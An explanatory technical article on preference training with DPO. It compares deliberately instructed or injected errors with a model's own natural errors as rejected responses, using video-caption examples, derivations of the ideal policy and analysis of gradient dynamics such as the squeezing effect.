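# Deliberately instructed errors versus naturally occurring errors as negatives in preference training

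## Preference pairs and where the rejected response comes from

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between responses. This stage usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce good answers. Each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The prompt may include an image or a video as well as words. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Over thousands of pairs, the model moves towards whatever the chosen responses share and the rejected responses lack.

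For the rejected response, often called the "negative", some developers collect natural errors, which are mistakes a model makes while trying to answer the ordinary prompt. Others create errors deliberately. They either tell a model to write a wrong answer, which gives an instructed error, or edit a mistake into an answer, which gives an injected error. Creating errors deliberately is convenient, but a model trained on them may learn to avoid mistakes it would never have made and keep making its own.

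In an invented example, a video shows a dog barking, then a door closing, then a car starting. The chosen caption gives the three events in that order. To get a rejected caption, a developer prompts a captioning model to describe all events as simultaneous, and it produces "a dog barks while a door closes and a car starts". Without that instruction, the model's usual error is to swap two events, so that the car starts before the door closes. Some published prompts are fairly similar to the one in this example.

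### What the loss does with a pair

Much of the work on rejected responses uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models*, train video models with this loss, where x is the prompt (here a video and a question), y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one:

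$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The policy π_θ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and θ is its adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. Each fraction therefore measures how far training has changed the probability of one response, and both equal 1 at the start. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 denotes the average over all pairs in the dataset.

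The implicit reward of a response is β log(π_θ/π_ref), and the loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward rises above the rejected one's. β comes from an older objective, which is to maximise a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. *Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs* (Vani, Jena and colleagues, 2025) gives this objective as the background to DPO. In the DPO loss, a larger β makes a given change in probability count for more, so the loss flattens out sooner and there is less pressure on the policy to move further. Li and colleagues set β to 0.3 for one model and 0.2 for another.

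The loss depends only on the difference inside the brackets, so it can fall even when the correct caption becomes less probable. Before training, that difference is 0, σ(0) is one half, and the loss on the pair is about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the correct dog-door-car caption and halves that of the rejected caption, the difference becomes 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.139, and the loss drops to about 0.626. The loss drops to the same value if the correct caption keeps its probability and the rejected one falls to a quarter, or if the correct caption loses half its probability and the rejected one falls to an eighth. Li and colleagues add a separate term that raises the probability of the chosen response directly.

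Other methods use rejected responses differently. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses reward-model training, in which a separate model learns to score chosen responses above rejected ones and reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards high scores. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does not need pairs because it learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable.

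### Where rejected responses come from

The most direct source of rejected responses is the policy. In *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), developers sample two captions of the same video from the model they are about to train. A language model compares each caption with a list of events from a reference caption and counts missing and invented events. The caption with the lower total error rate becomes the chosen response, and the developers discard pairs with nearly equal rates. If one caption has the dog, the door and the car in the correct order and the other swaps the door and the car, the swapped caption is an "own error", a natural error from the model being trained.

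However, a rejected sample from the policy need not be false. *AVC-DPO* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the rejected caption from the model's answer to a general query and the chosen caption from the same model's answer to a query that asks for temporal or spatial detail. A larger model scores both captions, and the pair is kept only if the scores differ by more than a set threshold. Many of the rejected captions are probably just vaguer than the chosen ones.

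The mistakes can instead come from another model. *AnyCap Project* (2025) pairs captions, mostly from a 78-billion-parameter model, with worse captions from an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. It uses the pairs mainly to train a separate model that corrects captions. Some of the worse captions are the small model's ordinary attempts at the task. In the running example, the worse caption would be the small model's own caption of the video, with whatever mistake it happened to contain.

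Instructed errors make up another part of the same dataset. The AnyCap prompt for video calls for a "slightly inferior" caption and lists permitted defects, such as misreading the order or duration of events. One example changes a person in a blue shirt walking along a path to a young man in a green shirt running along it.

For text, Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, offer a compact example. They build MediPhi, a family of small language models for clinical work, and prompt OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as a "subtle flaw introducer". GPT-4o receives an instruction, an input, a good output and one error type drawn at random from twelve:

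- faults of substance: factual inaccuracy, misinterpretation, faulty logic, simplistic reasoning, an answer that is only partly correct
- faults of length and detail: too many words, too few, or detail spread unevenly
- faults of wording: ambiguity, poor style, bad grammar, misspelling

The prompt instructs GPT-4o to write a response "marginally worse than the good output" that still looks reasonable at first glance. The resulting dataset has 130,852 triplets, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. About half of the twelve error types concern form or length more than truth, so "error" here means anything that makes an answer worse. Because GPT-4o starts from a good output and makes it worse on request, the errors are both instructed and injected.

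Errors can be injected without a model. In *CounterVid* (2026), developers join generated clips into a longer video, so they know the true order of the actions. They create the rejected description by reordering the clips' captions or substituting one caption for another. Reordering the running example would swap "a door closes" and "a car starts" in a correct caption. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) describes a similar procedure for video with audio, in which an event or timestamp in the annotation is changed to give a plausible but false account of which events happened together. The study also uses its fine-tuned model's incorrect outputs as rejected responses, so its training data includes both injected and naturally occurring errors.

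Developers can also keep the prompt the same and degrade the input. *TEMPLE* (2025) takes the chosen response from a clean video and the rejected response from a noised copy, an idea borrowed from the image method POVID. Li and colleagues give the model frames unrelated to the question, or only some of the relevant ones. If the frames showing the door are missing, a model might describe only the dog and the car.

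Vani and colleagues shuffle whole scenes and have GPT-4o-mini answer questions from the annotations of the shuffled video. In one pair, the real video opens with a title card about a giant UFO near the sun. The rejected answer puts pictures of the sun first and the title card after them.

### Deliberate errors and off-policy errors

A deliberately instructed error can be either on-policy or off-policy. A response is on-policy if the policy is likely to produce it when answering the ordinary prompt, and off-policy otherwise, whether or not anyone asked for the mistake. The DPO loss includes the probabilities of the responses but has no term for how a response was produced. Suppose a script swaps the door and the car in a correct caption, and the policy produces the same words by itself. Paired with the same chosen caption, the two rejected captions have exactly the same effect on training.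 An instruction can therefore affect training only through the text it tends to produce.

Natural errors can be well off-policy. A caption from AnyCap's 8-billion-parameter model is a genuine attempt at the task, but a different model might describe the scene in other words and emphasize other details. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, a few word choices that are unlikely under the policy can make the whole caption improbable, even if the policy often makes the same factual error.

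Instructed errors can be nearly on-policy. In one branch of their method, Vani and colleagues instruct the same model they are about to train, and several of their "bad" prompts are mild. One reads, "Incorporate elements that, though absent, would seamlessly fit into the temporal flow". A caption that adds one plausible event in the model's usual phrasing may differ little from what the model invents without being told to. Vani and colleagues also corrupt the video frames, for example by lowering their resolution, which produces errors without requesting them. But the resulting answer responds to a different input, so the model may be unlikely to give it when shown the clean video.

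The content of the instruction matters as much as its strength. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) includes a prompt for writing false descriptions of videos, which allows "A then B" to be changed to "B then A". A developer with the dog video could use a similar prompt to request the error that the captioning model already makes. The instruction to call everything simultaneous would instead produce a claim that the model seldom makes in this illustration.

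Real models' errors may not match the illustration. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), an evaluation based on human corrections of video captions, groups errors of order, timing, duration, repetition and simultaneity into a single temporal category, so graders of real captions evidently need to allow for false simultaneity. *SEASON* (2025) includes captions in which a model describes a street as full of people and vehicles "simultaneously", but the prompt had offered that description as one of three options. Captioning with such an option in the prompt is a different task from captioning without one. A developer has to measure how often a particular captioner swaps events and how often it merges them.

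Earlier training can also move a response from off-policy towards on-policy. Before preference training, Corbeil and colleagues fine-tune MediPhi's 3.8-billion-parameter base model on the large GPT-4o collection from which they later draw the chosen responses. GPT-4o also wrote the rejected responses, so neither half of a pair comes from the policy itself. But the fine-tuning presumably makes GPT-4o's style more probable under the policy, and with it much of the text in the rejected responses. Deliberate spelling mistakes probably remain unlikely, since the fine-tuning data would contain few of them.

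### Why developers stage errors

When an error is deliberately instructed, the instruction also supplies its label. Yang and colleagues point out that two answers sampled from the same prompt are often so close in quality that a judge's preference between them is mostly noise. Their method pairs an answer to a prompt that encourages some attribute with an answer to a prompt that discourages it, and labels each answer by its prompt. They describe this as a tradeoff in which the examples lie further from the boundary between good and bad, but the labels are more accurate on average. The greater distance is a drawback here, because the distinctions that a policy gets wrong without instruction may well lie near that boundary.

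The way an error is produced does not guarantee that the preference label is correct. The AnyCap team checked a random 5 per cent of its data by hand and found over 95 per cent compliance with human preferences, which is good but leaves some pairs in doubt. Li and colleagues warn that an answer generated from incomplete frames can be better than one generated from the full set. They use GPT-4o-mini to remove such pairs, along with pairs whose chosen response is false, so they still rely on a judge model, which producing the errors deliberately might have made unnecessary.

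Developers who can do without a judge save a good deal of work. A judge of video captions, for example, needs a reliable record of what happened in the video. *SynPO* (2025) prompts a language model to score a caption of a whole video against captions of its segments, with a warning that the segment captions are not fully accurate. A developer who creates an error by swapping "door" and "car" in a correct caption doesn't need this comparison, but someone still has to check that the original caption is correct.

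Inducing errors deliberately also lets a developer choose their type, whereas sampling gives whatever errors the model happens to make. *TEMPLE* reports a hand count on 19 videos in which captions from Qwen2-VL-7B had a precision of 74.4 per cent and a recall of 35.0 per cent, meaning that they left out about two thirds of the events the annotators had marked. A developer who sampled rejected captions from that model would collect many omissions, and those pairs could teach little about the order of events. Corbeil and colleagues avoid an uneven mix of errors by choosing the error type at random.

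The last reason is that a strong model might make too few mistakes to sample. That is plausible for tasks on which models now rarely fail, but it is not true of video captioning. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* reports at least one factual error in 24.9 per cent of the best model's captions and 46.4 per cent of the worst model's. Scarcity matters more when a developer wants one narrow kind of mistake. If a model swapped two events in one caption out of fifty, the developer would have to sample and check some 500,000 captions to collect 10,000 such errors, about the number of pairs that Li and colleagues use for each model.

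## Theory: what the ideal solution of the DPO loss learns from each kind of error

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best solution of the DPO loss can be written as a one-line formula. The formula shows which probabilities each kind of rejected response would lower if training ran perfectly. Real training stops well short of this solution, but the direction of the predicted changes is still informative.

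### Deriving the ideal policy

For a single prompt, such as the video of the dog, the door and the car, let p⁺(y) be the share of chosen responses that are the text y, and p⁻(y) the share of rejected responses that are. Assume the developer draws the two halves of each pair independently, so knowing the chosen caption doesn't help predict the rejected one.

Now take two captions, a and b. A pair with a as the chosen half and b as the rejected half turns up with probability p⁺(a)p⁻(b). The reverse pair turns up with probability p⁺(b)p⁻(a). Let η be the fraction of pairs containing both captions in which a is the chosen half. The odds are then

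$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \frac{p^+(a)\,p^-(b)}{p^+(b)\,p^-(a)} = \frac{p^+(a)/p^-(a)}{p^+(b)/p^-(b)}$$

The DPO loss is a logistic regression on these labels. If d is the implicit reward of a minus the implicit reward of b, the average loss on pairs containing both captions is −η log σ(d) − (1−η) log σ(−d), and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − η. The slope is zero when σ(d) = η, so d equals the log of the odds above. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this result, which is standard for logistic loss, that a function minimises the loss exactly when it equals the log-odds of the preference for every pair.

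The log of the odds splits into one term for a and one for b. A single implicit reward therefore fits every pair at once:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{p^+(y\mid x)}{p^-(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The constant c(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels in every comparison. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives the ideal policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p^+(y\mid x)}{p^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

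Here Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula differently in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the policy to zero.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) connects this result to the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of preferences. In that model, every response has a score, and the probability of preferring one response to another is σ of the difference in their scores. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the model holds exactly, with log(p⁺/p⁻) as the score. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can arrange this by using separate "good" and "bad" generators. The model then holds even if nobody has judged which response is better. The score that DPO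 recovers from such data measures the strength of the evidence that a text came from the good generator rather than the bad one.

As a check, if β is 1 and the rejected responses are ordinary samples from the reference model, then p⁻ and π_ref cancel and the ideal policy is p⁺. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) use negatives of this kind in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Their method takes chosen responses from a fine-tuning dataset and rejected responses from the model's own latest output. In their theorem, which has the same form, each round raises the probability of responses that the model gives less often than the dataset does and lowers the probability of those it gives more often. Training stops when the two distributions match.

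### Four captions

Suppose the captioner has only four possible outputs for the video and β is 1. The shares in the first four columns of numbers below are hypothetical. The instructed negatives come from the prompt to describe all events as simultaneous, which works 85 per cent of the time. The own errors are samples from the reference model that a judge has marked as mistakes, but the judge also wrongly marks one correct caption in twenty.

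| Caption | Reference model | Chosen | Instructed negatives | Own errors | Policy after instructed negatives | Policy after own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 60% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Swapped order | 28% | 6% | 5% | 65% | 3.0% | 0.24% |
| Omitted event | 10% | 3% | 5% | 25% | 0.54% | 0.11% |
| All simultaneous | 2% | 1% | 85% | 5% | 0.002% | 0.04% |

With instructed negatives, the swapped caption has a weight of 0.28 × 0.06/0.05, or 0.336, and the correct caption 0.60 × 0.90/0.05, or 10.8. All four weights add up to about 11.2, so the swapped caption has 3.0 per cent of the total. With the model's own errors, the swapped caption's weight is 0.28 × 0.06/0.65, or about 0.026, out of a total of about 10.8.

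The swapped caption is slightly more common among the chosen captions than among the instructed negatives, so its weight rises from 0.28 to 0.336. Its probability still falls, because the correct caption's weight rises eighteenfold and the probabilities must sum to 1.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the ideal policy as the ratio of two responses' probabilities, which removes Z(x) and makes the example easier to follow. The reference model's odds of a swapped caption against a correct one are 28 to 60. The chosen captions divide those odds by 15, because 90 per cent of them are correct and 6 per cent are swapped. The model's own errors, used as negatives, divide the odds by a further 13, because 65 per cent of them are swapped and 5 per cent are correct. The instructed negatives contain equal shares of the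 two and don't change the odds further, so in that condition the policy learns about event order only from the chosen captions.

Raw samples from the reference model would be even worse negatives. By the special case above, the policy would match the chosen captions and swap events 6 per cent of the time, twice as often as with instructed negatives. The advantage of the model's own errors in this example therefore depends on the judge's selection as well as on their source.

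The percentages depend heavily on β. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range. At 0.1 the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, which would put the swapped caption's ideal share below one in a trillion with either kind of negative. No real captioner comes close to this, and Kim and colleagues note that limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation often keep training from reaching the optimum. The example is useful mainly for showing how strongly training pushes against each mistake, which is much less sensitive to where training stops.

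### How much the rejected distribution matters

Pan and colleagues argue from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, while the rejected responses matter less, and they test this by training models. They reason that two rejected distributions may differ only where chosen responses are rare. The ratio p⁺/p⁻ can then be small in that region for both distributions, so the two resulting policies are very similar.

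The four captions fit that description fairly well, since the two rejected distributions differ only in their mistakes, and those mistakes make up a tenth of the chosen captions. The share of correct captions is similar, at 96.5 and 99.6 per cent, but the swapped caption is more than twelve times as common after instructed negatives than after natural ones. The ratio is small only if a mistake is much more common among rejected captions than among chosen ones, and a swapped caption is rare in both when the instruction asks for something else. An average score could hide this difference, but a test of event order would probably show it.

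The claimed limit, that the policy can do no better than copy the chosen distribution, holds when β is 1 and the negatives are raw samples. But both policies in the table are correct more often than the chosen captions, so a rejected set with many mistakes can raise the ideal policy above the average quality of the chosen set.

Developers disagree about whether the two halves of a pair should contrast strongly or differ only in detail. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, approach the dispute by solving for the best rejected distribution. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model, which is roughly true when developers have already fine-tuned it on them. Given a target policy π*, the rejected responses should then follow

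$$p^-(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

This favours responses that the reference model gives often and the target policy would give less often. If the target is the distribution in the "Chosen" column and β is 1, the ideal negatives are 19 per cent correct captions, 63 per cent swapped, 16 per cent with an omission and 2 per cent simultaneous. This mix is much closer to the model's own errors in the table than to the instructed ones.

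Won and colleagues checked their result on small artificial distributions, where they could sample negatives from exactly the right source. DPO recovered the target policy and came closer to it than four other losses did. A developer of a real model cannot apply the formula directly, because it requires the probabilities of the policy that training is meant to find. But the formula suggests choosing negatives by how much the model overproduces them, rather than by contrast or similarity.

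### Surface features and the missing instruction

The ratio p⁺/p⁻ depends on the whole text, including length, tone and phrasing. Suppose the word "while" appears in 5 per cent of chosen captions and 80 per cent of instructed negatives, regardless of what else the captions contain. A caption then loses log 16, or about 2.8, of implicit reward for containing the word. The loss does not distinguish the false claim of simultaneity from the vocabulary that usually expresses it. A model trained this way may start to avoid "while" even when captioning videos in which two events do overlap.

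Yang and colleagues anticipate the problem when they advise making the prompts for good and bad answers look as similar as possible. In one of their examples, the prompts differ only in the words "harmless" and "harmful". The answers should then differ a great deal in the intended attribute and very little in anything else. Yang and colleagues often find it more worthwhile to make the prompts similar than to make the contrast stronger. In the formula, matching the prompts keeps the ratio for irrelevant features near 1.

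Natural errors can also come with surface features. If the chosen captions come from a stronger model and the rejected ones from the policy, the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities includes every stylistic difference between the two models. DPO will then make the policy's habitual phrasing less likely along with its mistakes. A developer can avoid most of this by sampling both captions from the policy, or by editing a mistake into a copy of the chosen caption.

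When an error is instructed, the training pair usually omits the instruction, so the loss evaluates the response as an answer to the ordinary prompt. In the example, the caption claiming that everything happened at once has a probability of 85 per cent with the instruction and 2 per cent without it, and the loss uses the 2 per cent. Eliminating that caption would directly remove only 2 of the reference model's 40 percentage points of error.

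If the developer left the order in the prompt, the pair would instead teach the model to disregard such orders. With the order removed, the loss doesn't directly constrain how the model responds when someone does ask for a false caption, so any change in that behavior is a side effect.

The loss also does not constrain the implicit reward of a response that neither distribution contains, because the response's ratio is zero divided by zero. Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step leaves the probability of such a response unchanged, but their proof treats each response as separately adjustable and ignores the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so a caption that never appears in the data can become more or less likely because it resembles one that does. If neither the instructed negatives nor the chosen captions included swapped captions,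 the way the network generalises would determine whether swapped captions became more or less likely.

### When the assumptions fail

Assuming independent draws is reasonable when a developer collects good captions from one source and mistakes from another, but not when a developer samples two captions and asks a judge to sort them, because the judge's decision makes the chosen and rejected captions depend on each other. In the second case, the ideal implicit reward follows the judge's log-odds. If those log-odds come from a score s(y), the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(s/β), and the frequency of each caption doesn't affect it as long as the data include the relevant comparisons. The model's own errors then have no special effect on the ideal solution, although they still affect how quickly a model can approach it.

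A judge's preferences may not come from a score. Wills and colleagues show that if they do, the log-odds must sum to zero around any three responses (a against b, b against c, c against a). A judge who prefers a to b for its accuracy, b to c for its detail and c to a for its style would violate this condition, and a larger network would not help. Independent draws always satisfy the condition.

Injected errors break independence in another way. Pukdee and colleagues cite editing one response to produce the other as an example of a strong violation. If a script swaps two events in each chosen caption, each edited caption is compared only with its original, which always wins. The log-odds are infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, and the result depends on when training stops. More generally, Pukdee and colleagues show that when no score fits the preferences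 exactly, training finds the closest approximation, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The advantage of edited pairs is that both responses have nearly identical length and phrasing, so most surface features cancel.

Real datasets are also finite. A long caption rarely appears twice, so nearly every response appears only as chosen or only as rejected, and the model has to estimate ratios from features that many captions share. The number of relevant comparisons then matters. Among 10,000 pairs from the four-caption example, about 5,880 compare a correct caption with a swapped one if the negatives are the model's own errors, compared with about 480 if the negatives are instructed errors.

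Pukdee and colleagues call the general property connectivity, meaning how well the compared pairs determine the scores of the responses that a developer cares about. In simulations with 16 items, they varied the negatives from very low-scoring to very high-scoring while keeping the ideal solution the same. Both extremes reduced connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

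The remaining assumption is that the policy has one free parameter for each response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that without this assumption, DPO finds a compromise among the comparisons, weighted by how often each one occurs. In the paper's example, the policy has three responses and a single adjustable number. Raising that number makes the second-best response more probable and the best one less probable. If most pairs compare the second-best response with the worst, DPO raises the number to fit them, and the average reward falls below its starting value, even with unlimited and perfectly labelled data.

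Something similar could happen to the captioner. The correct caption, the swapped caption and the caption with an omission all list events in sequence. Suppose the model could adjust only its preference for sequences over simultaneity. Instructed negatives would teach it to drop the simultaneous caption, and the other three would share that caption's 2 per cent probability in proportion to their own. The swapped caption would rise from 28 to about 28.6 per cent. Real captioners are far more flexible, but they do share parameters between captions with similar wording.

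### The case for staged errors

The best theoretical argument for staged errors is that judges are unreliable. Yang and colleagues quantify this with a simple model in an appendix. The true quality of answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge perceives each answer's quality with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. When both answers come from the same prompt, the judge labels 75 per cent of pairs correctly. On hard pairs, whose true qualities differ by at most 0.2, it labels only 52.8 per cent correctly.

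If the answers instead come from two contrasting prompts whose average qualities differ by 3, and each answer is labelled by its prompt, about 98 per cent of all labels are correct on the same assumptions. Accuracy on the hard pairs also rises, to 57.4 per cent, because even when two answers are close in quality, the one from the better prompt is more often slightly better. Contrasting prompts can therefore label hard pairs more accurately than a noisy judge, although these are the distinctions for which the model's own errors seem best suited.

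However, contrasting prompts produce far fewer hard pairs, about 1.2 per cent of the data compared with about 11 per cent when both answers come from one prompt. Per 10,000 pairs, correct labels on hard pairs outnumber incorrect ones by about 63 with a single prompt and about 18 with contrasting prompts. By this measure the contrasting data hold less information about fine distinctions, so their advantage has to come from what the model learns from easier pairs and can apply to harder ones. Yang and colleagues recommend a gap wide enough to give reliable labels but not so wide that every pair becomes trivial. They also suggest milder prompts for larger models, whose answers and judgements probably vary less.

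Labels from contrasting prompts are not especially accurate. Yang and colleagues compared them with labels from a separate reward model trained on human preferences. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the prompt-based labels matched the reward model's on 54 per cent of harmlessness pairs and 68 per cent of helpfulness pairs, while labels from an AI judge matched on 44 and 56 per cent. The reward model is imperfect, but the prompt-based labels also matched it more often than the AI judge's did with a 30-billion-parameter generator.

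The four captions give a rough idea of how bad a judge must be before instructed negatives work as well as the model's own errors. If the judge rejects more correct captions, while the mistakes keep their relative proportions and the chosen set stays the same, own errors lose their advantage on swapped order when about 41 per cent of the rejected captions are correct. Since 60 per cent of the reference model's captions are correct, that judge would do only modestly better than rejecting captions at random. A judge may well be that poor on long videos or subtle medical answers, but probably not on short, well-annotated clips.

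A larger contrast also helps when data are scarce, because a model can misjudge two scores slightly and still rank them correctly if they are far apart. Pukdee and colleagues confirm this in simulations, where the benefit is greatest in small samples. But the contrast has to be between the correct caption and an error the captioner often makes. The instructed negatives in the example create their widest gap between the correct caption and the simultaneous one, which the captioner seldom produces.

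In theory, staged errors look best when the developer already knows what the model gets wrong. If the instruction asked for two events in the wrong order, and 85 per cent of the negatives were swapped captions with 5 per cent for each other kind of caption, the trained model would give the swapped caption a probability of about 0.18 per cent, slightly lower than if it had trained on its own errors. Omissions would stay near 0.55 per cent, about five times their level after training on its own errors, because the instruction did not ask for any.

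## Studies of training: which probabilities DPO lowers

A real training run starts at the reference model, takes a limited number of small steps and stops long before it reaches the ideal policy. Each step follows the gradient of the loss, so the gradient determines which probabilities change first and how long each preference pair keeps changing them.

### The gradient and its weight

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write out the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the policy's parameters:

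$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y^-)-r(y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here r is the implicit reward. Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so the first term in the last bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and the second pushes the probability of the rejected response down. The factor in front, σ(r(y⁻) − r(y⁺)), is the weight of the pair.

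Before training, both implicit rewards are 0, so every pair has a weight of one half, regardless of where the rejected caption came from. This is true even if the reference model already finds the rejected caption a million times less likely than the chosen one. DPO's early updates can therefore strongly penalize mistakes that the model would almost never make.

The weight DPO gives a pair shrinks as training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. If β is 0.1 and training halves the probability of each token in a 30-token rejected caption while the chosen caption's probability stays the same, the weight drops from 1/2 to 1/9.

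Staged pairs can reach that point quickly if their rejected captions share a surface cue, such as the word "while". Once the model has learned from the first few hundred pairs to avoid the cue, the rejected captions in all the other pairs become less probable too, so the weights of those pairs shrink even before training reaches them. Since the weight multiplies both terms, these pairs lose most of their ability to raise the correct caption's probability.

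A model's own errors usually have less in common than instructed ones. It may swap a door and a car in one video's caption and omit a telephone from another's, so no single word identifies the mistake, and the policy has to use the video to tell the preferred caption from the rejected one. The gap then grows slowly, and the weight stays near one half for longer. A script that swaps random events would produce pairs with the same advantage, because its errors would also lack the shared cue that instructions tend to create.

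### One step on four captions

A small example illustrates the gradient's side effects. Suppose that, for a harder video than the earlier one, the captioner gives the correct caption 35 per cent of the time, gives the swapped caption 55 per cent of the time, omits an event 8 per cent of the time, and calls all the events simultaneous 2 per cent of the time.

This example treats the four captions as options in a single softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores (logits) into probabilities. A step of size 1 that pushes down one caption lowers its logit by 1 and also raises each caption's logit, including that one's, by its own current probability. A step that pushes up the correct caption does the reverse. The table gives the probabilities after one step, leaving out β and the pair's weight.

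| Caption | Start | Push down simultaneous | Push down swapped | Push up correct | Push up correct, push down simultaneous | Push up correct, push down swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 35% | 32% | 52% | 62% | 60% | 76% |
| Swapped order | 55% | 62% | 37% | 29% | 35% | 16% |
| Omitted event | 8% | 5.6% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| All simultaneous | 2% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

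Lowering the probability of the simultaneous caption alone makes the model worse. That caption's probability falls from only 2% to 0.5%, yet the swapped caption's rises by almost 7 percentage points. The rest of that gain comes from the correct caption and the caption with an omission. The swapped caption was already the most likely, and its lead grows because its logit rises by 0.55 while the correct caption's rises by only 0.35.

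This side effect is harmless when the caption the model rates most probable is correct. On the earlier video, where the correct caption started at 60 per cent, the same push would raise it to 69 per cent. An unlikely negative is harmful on the examples the model gets wrong, which are the ones the developer most wants to fix.

DPO also has a chosen term, and when both terms act at the same position, their side effects on other logits cancel. The chosen caption's logit rises by 1, the rejected caption's falls by 1, and the others stay the same. The correct caption's probability reaches 60 per cent with the staged negative and 76 per cent with the model's own error.

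Pushing up the correct caption with no negative gives 62 per cent, slightly better than with the staged negative. The chosen term alone would lower the swapped caption's logit by 0.55, but the staged negative cancels this useful effect.

Real captions are sequences of tokens, and the two terms act on the same probabilities only where both captions have had the same words so far. If the chosen caption begins "a dog barks, then" and the rejected one "a dog barks while", the terms cancel completely on "a dog barks". At the first difference, they work as in the last two columns. After that, the contexts differ, and the negative term acts alone on whatever follows "while".

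The harm it does there depends on how unlikely the remaining words are. After "a dog barks while", the words "a door closes" are quite natural, so the push resembles the third column more than the second. A caption in another model's style may contain unlikely words throughout.

### Unlikely negatives and the squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the flow of probability in the second column the squeezing effect. For a single softmax choice, they prove that training against one label lowers its probability and raises that of whichever other label was most likely before. They describe the rest as trends: likely labels tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, the effect is stronger when the distribution is concentrated on a few labels, and it is strongest when the rejected label was already improbable.

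Ren and Sutherland developed the idea to explain why, in their own DPO runs, the probability of the chosen response gradually fell along with that of the rejected response and every similar response they tracked. They argue that the lost probability went to the model's single most likely output, which might resemble neither the chosen nor the rejected response. This would also explain why some models repeat the same phrases after long DPO training.

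The fall in probability was steeper when the model had been fine-tuned for longer before DPO. This complicates the case for fine-tuning a model on text in the style of the preference data. The extra training can make both responses more likely under the policy, but it also concentrates the distribution, which makes any negative that remains unlikely more harmful.

Ren and Sutherland propose including the rejected responses in the supervised stage, so that they are no longer improbable when DPO lowers their probability. With deliberately instructed errors, a developer would first train the model to make the mistake and then train it not to. Ren and Sutherland call the method counter-intuitive. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) attributes the effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent", which leaves open the possibility that well-chosen negatives might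 avoid it.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the negative term makes errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and that sharpness-aware training, which favours flatter regions, is another way to reduce the squeezing.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports the pattern that squeezing would produce, in models that caption images. The researchers trained on 10,000 simple examples from COCO, a collection of photographs with human captions, and compared outputs before and after training. After ordinary DPO, the top token often had more than 80 per cent of the probability, compared with 50 to 60 per cent under their own method. Expected calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under DPO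 and stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 under their method.

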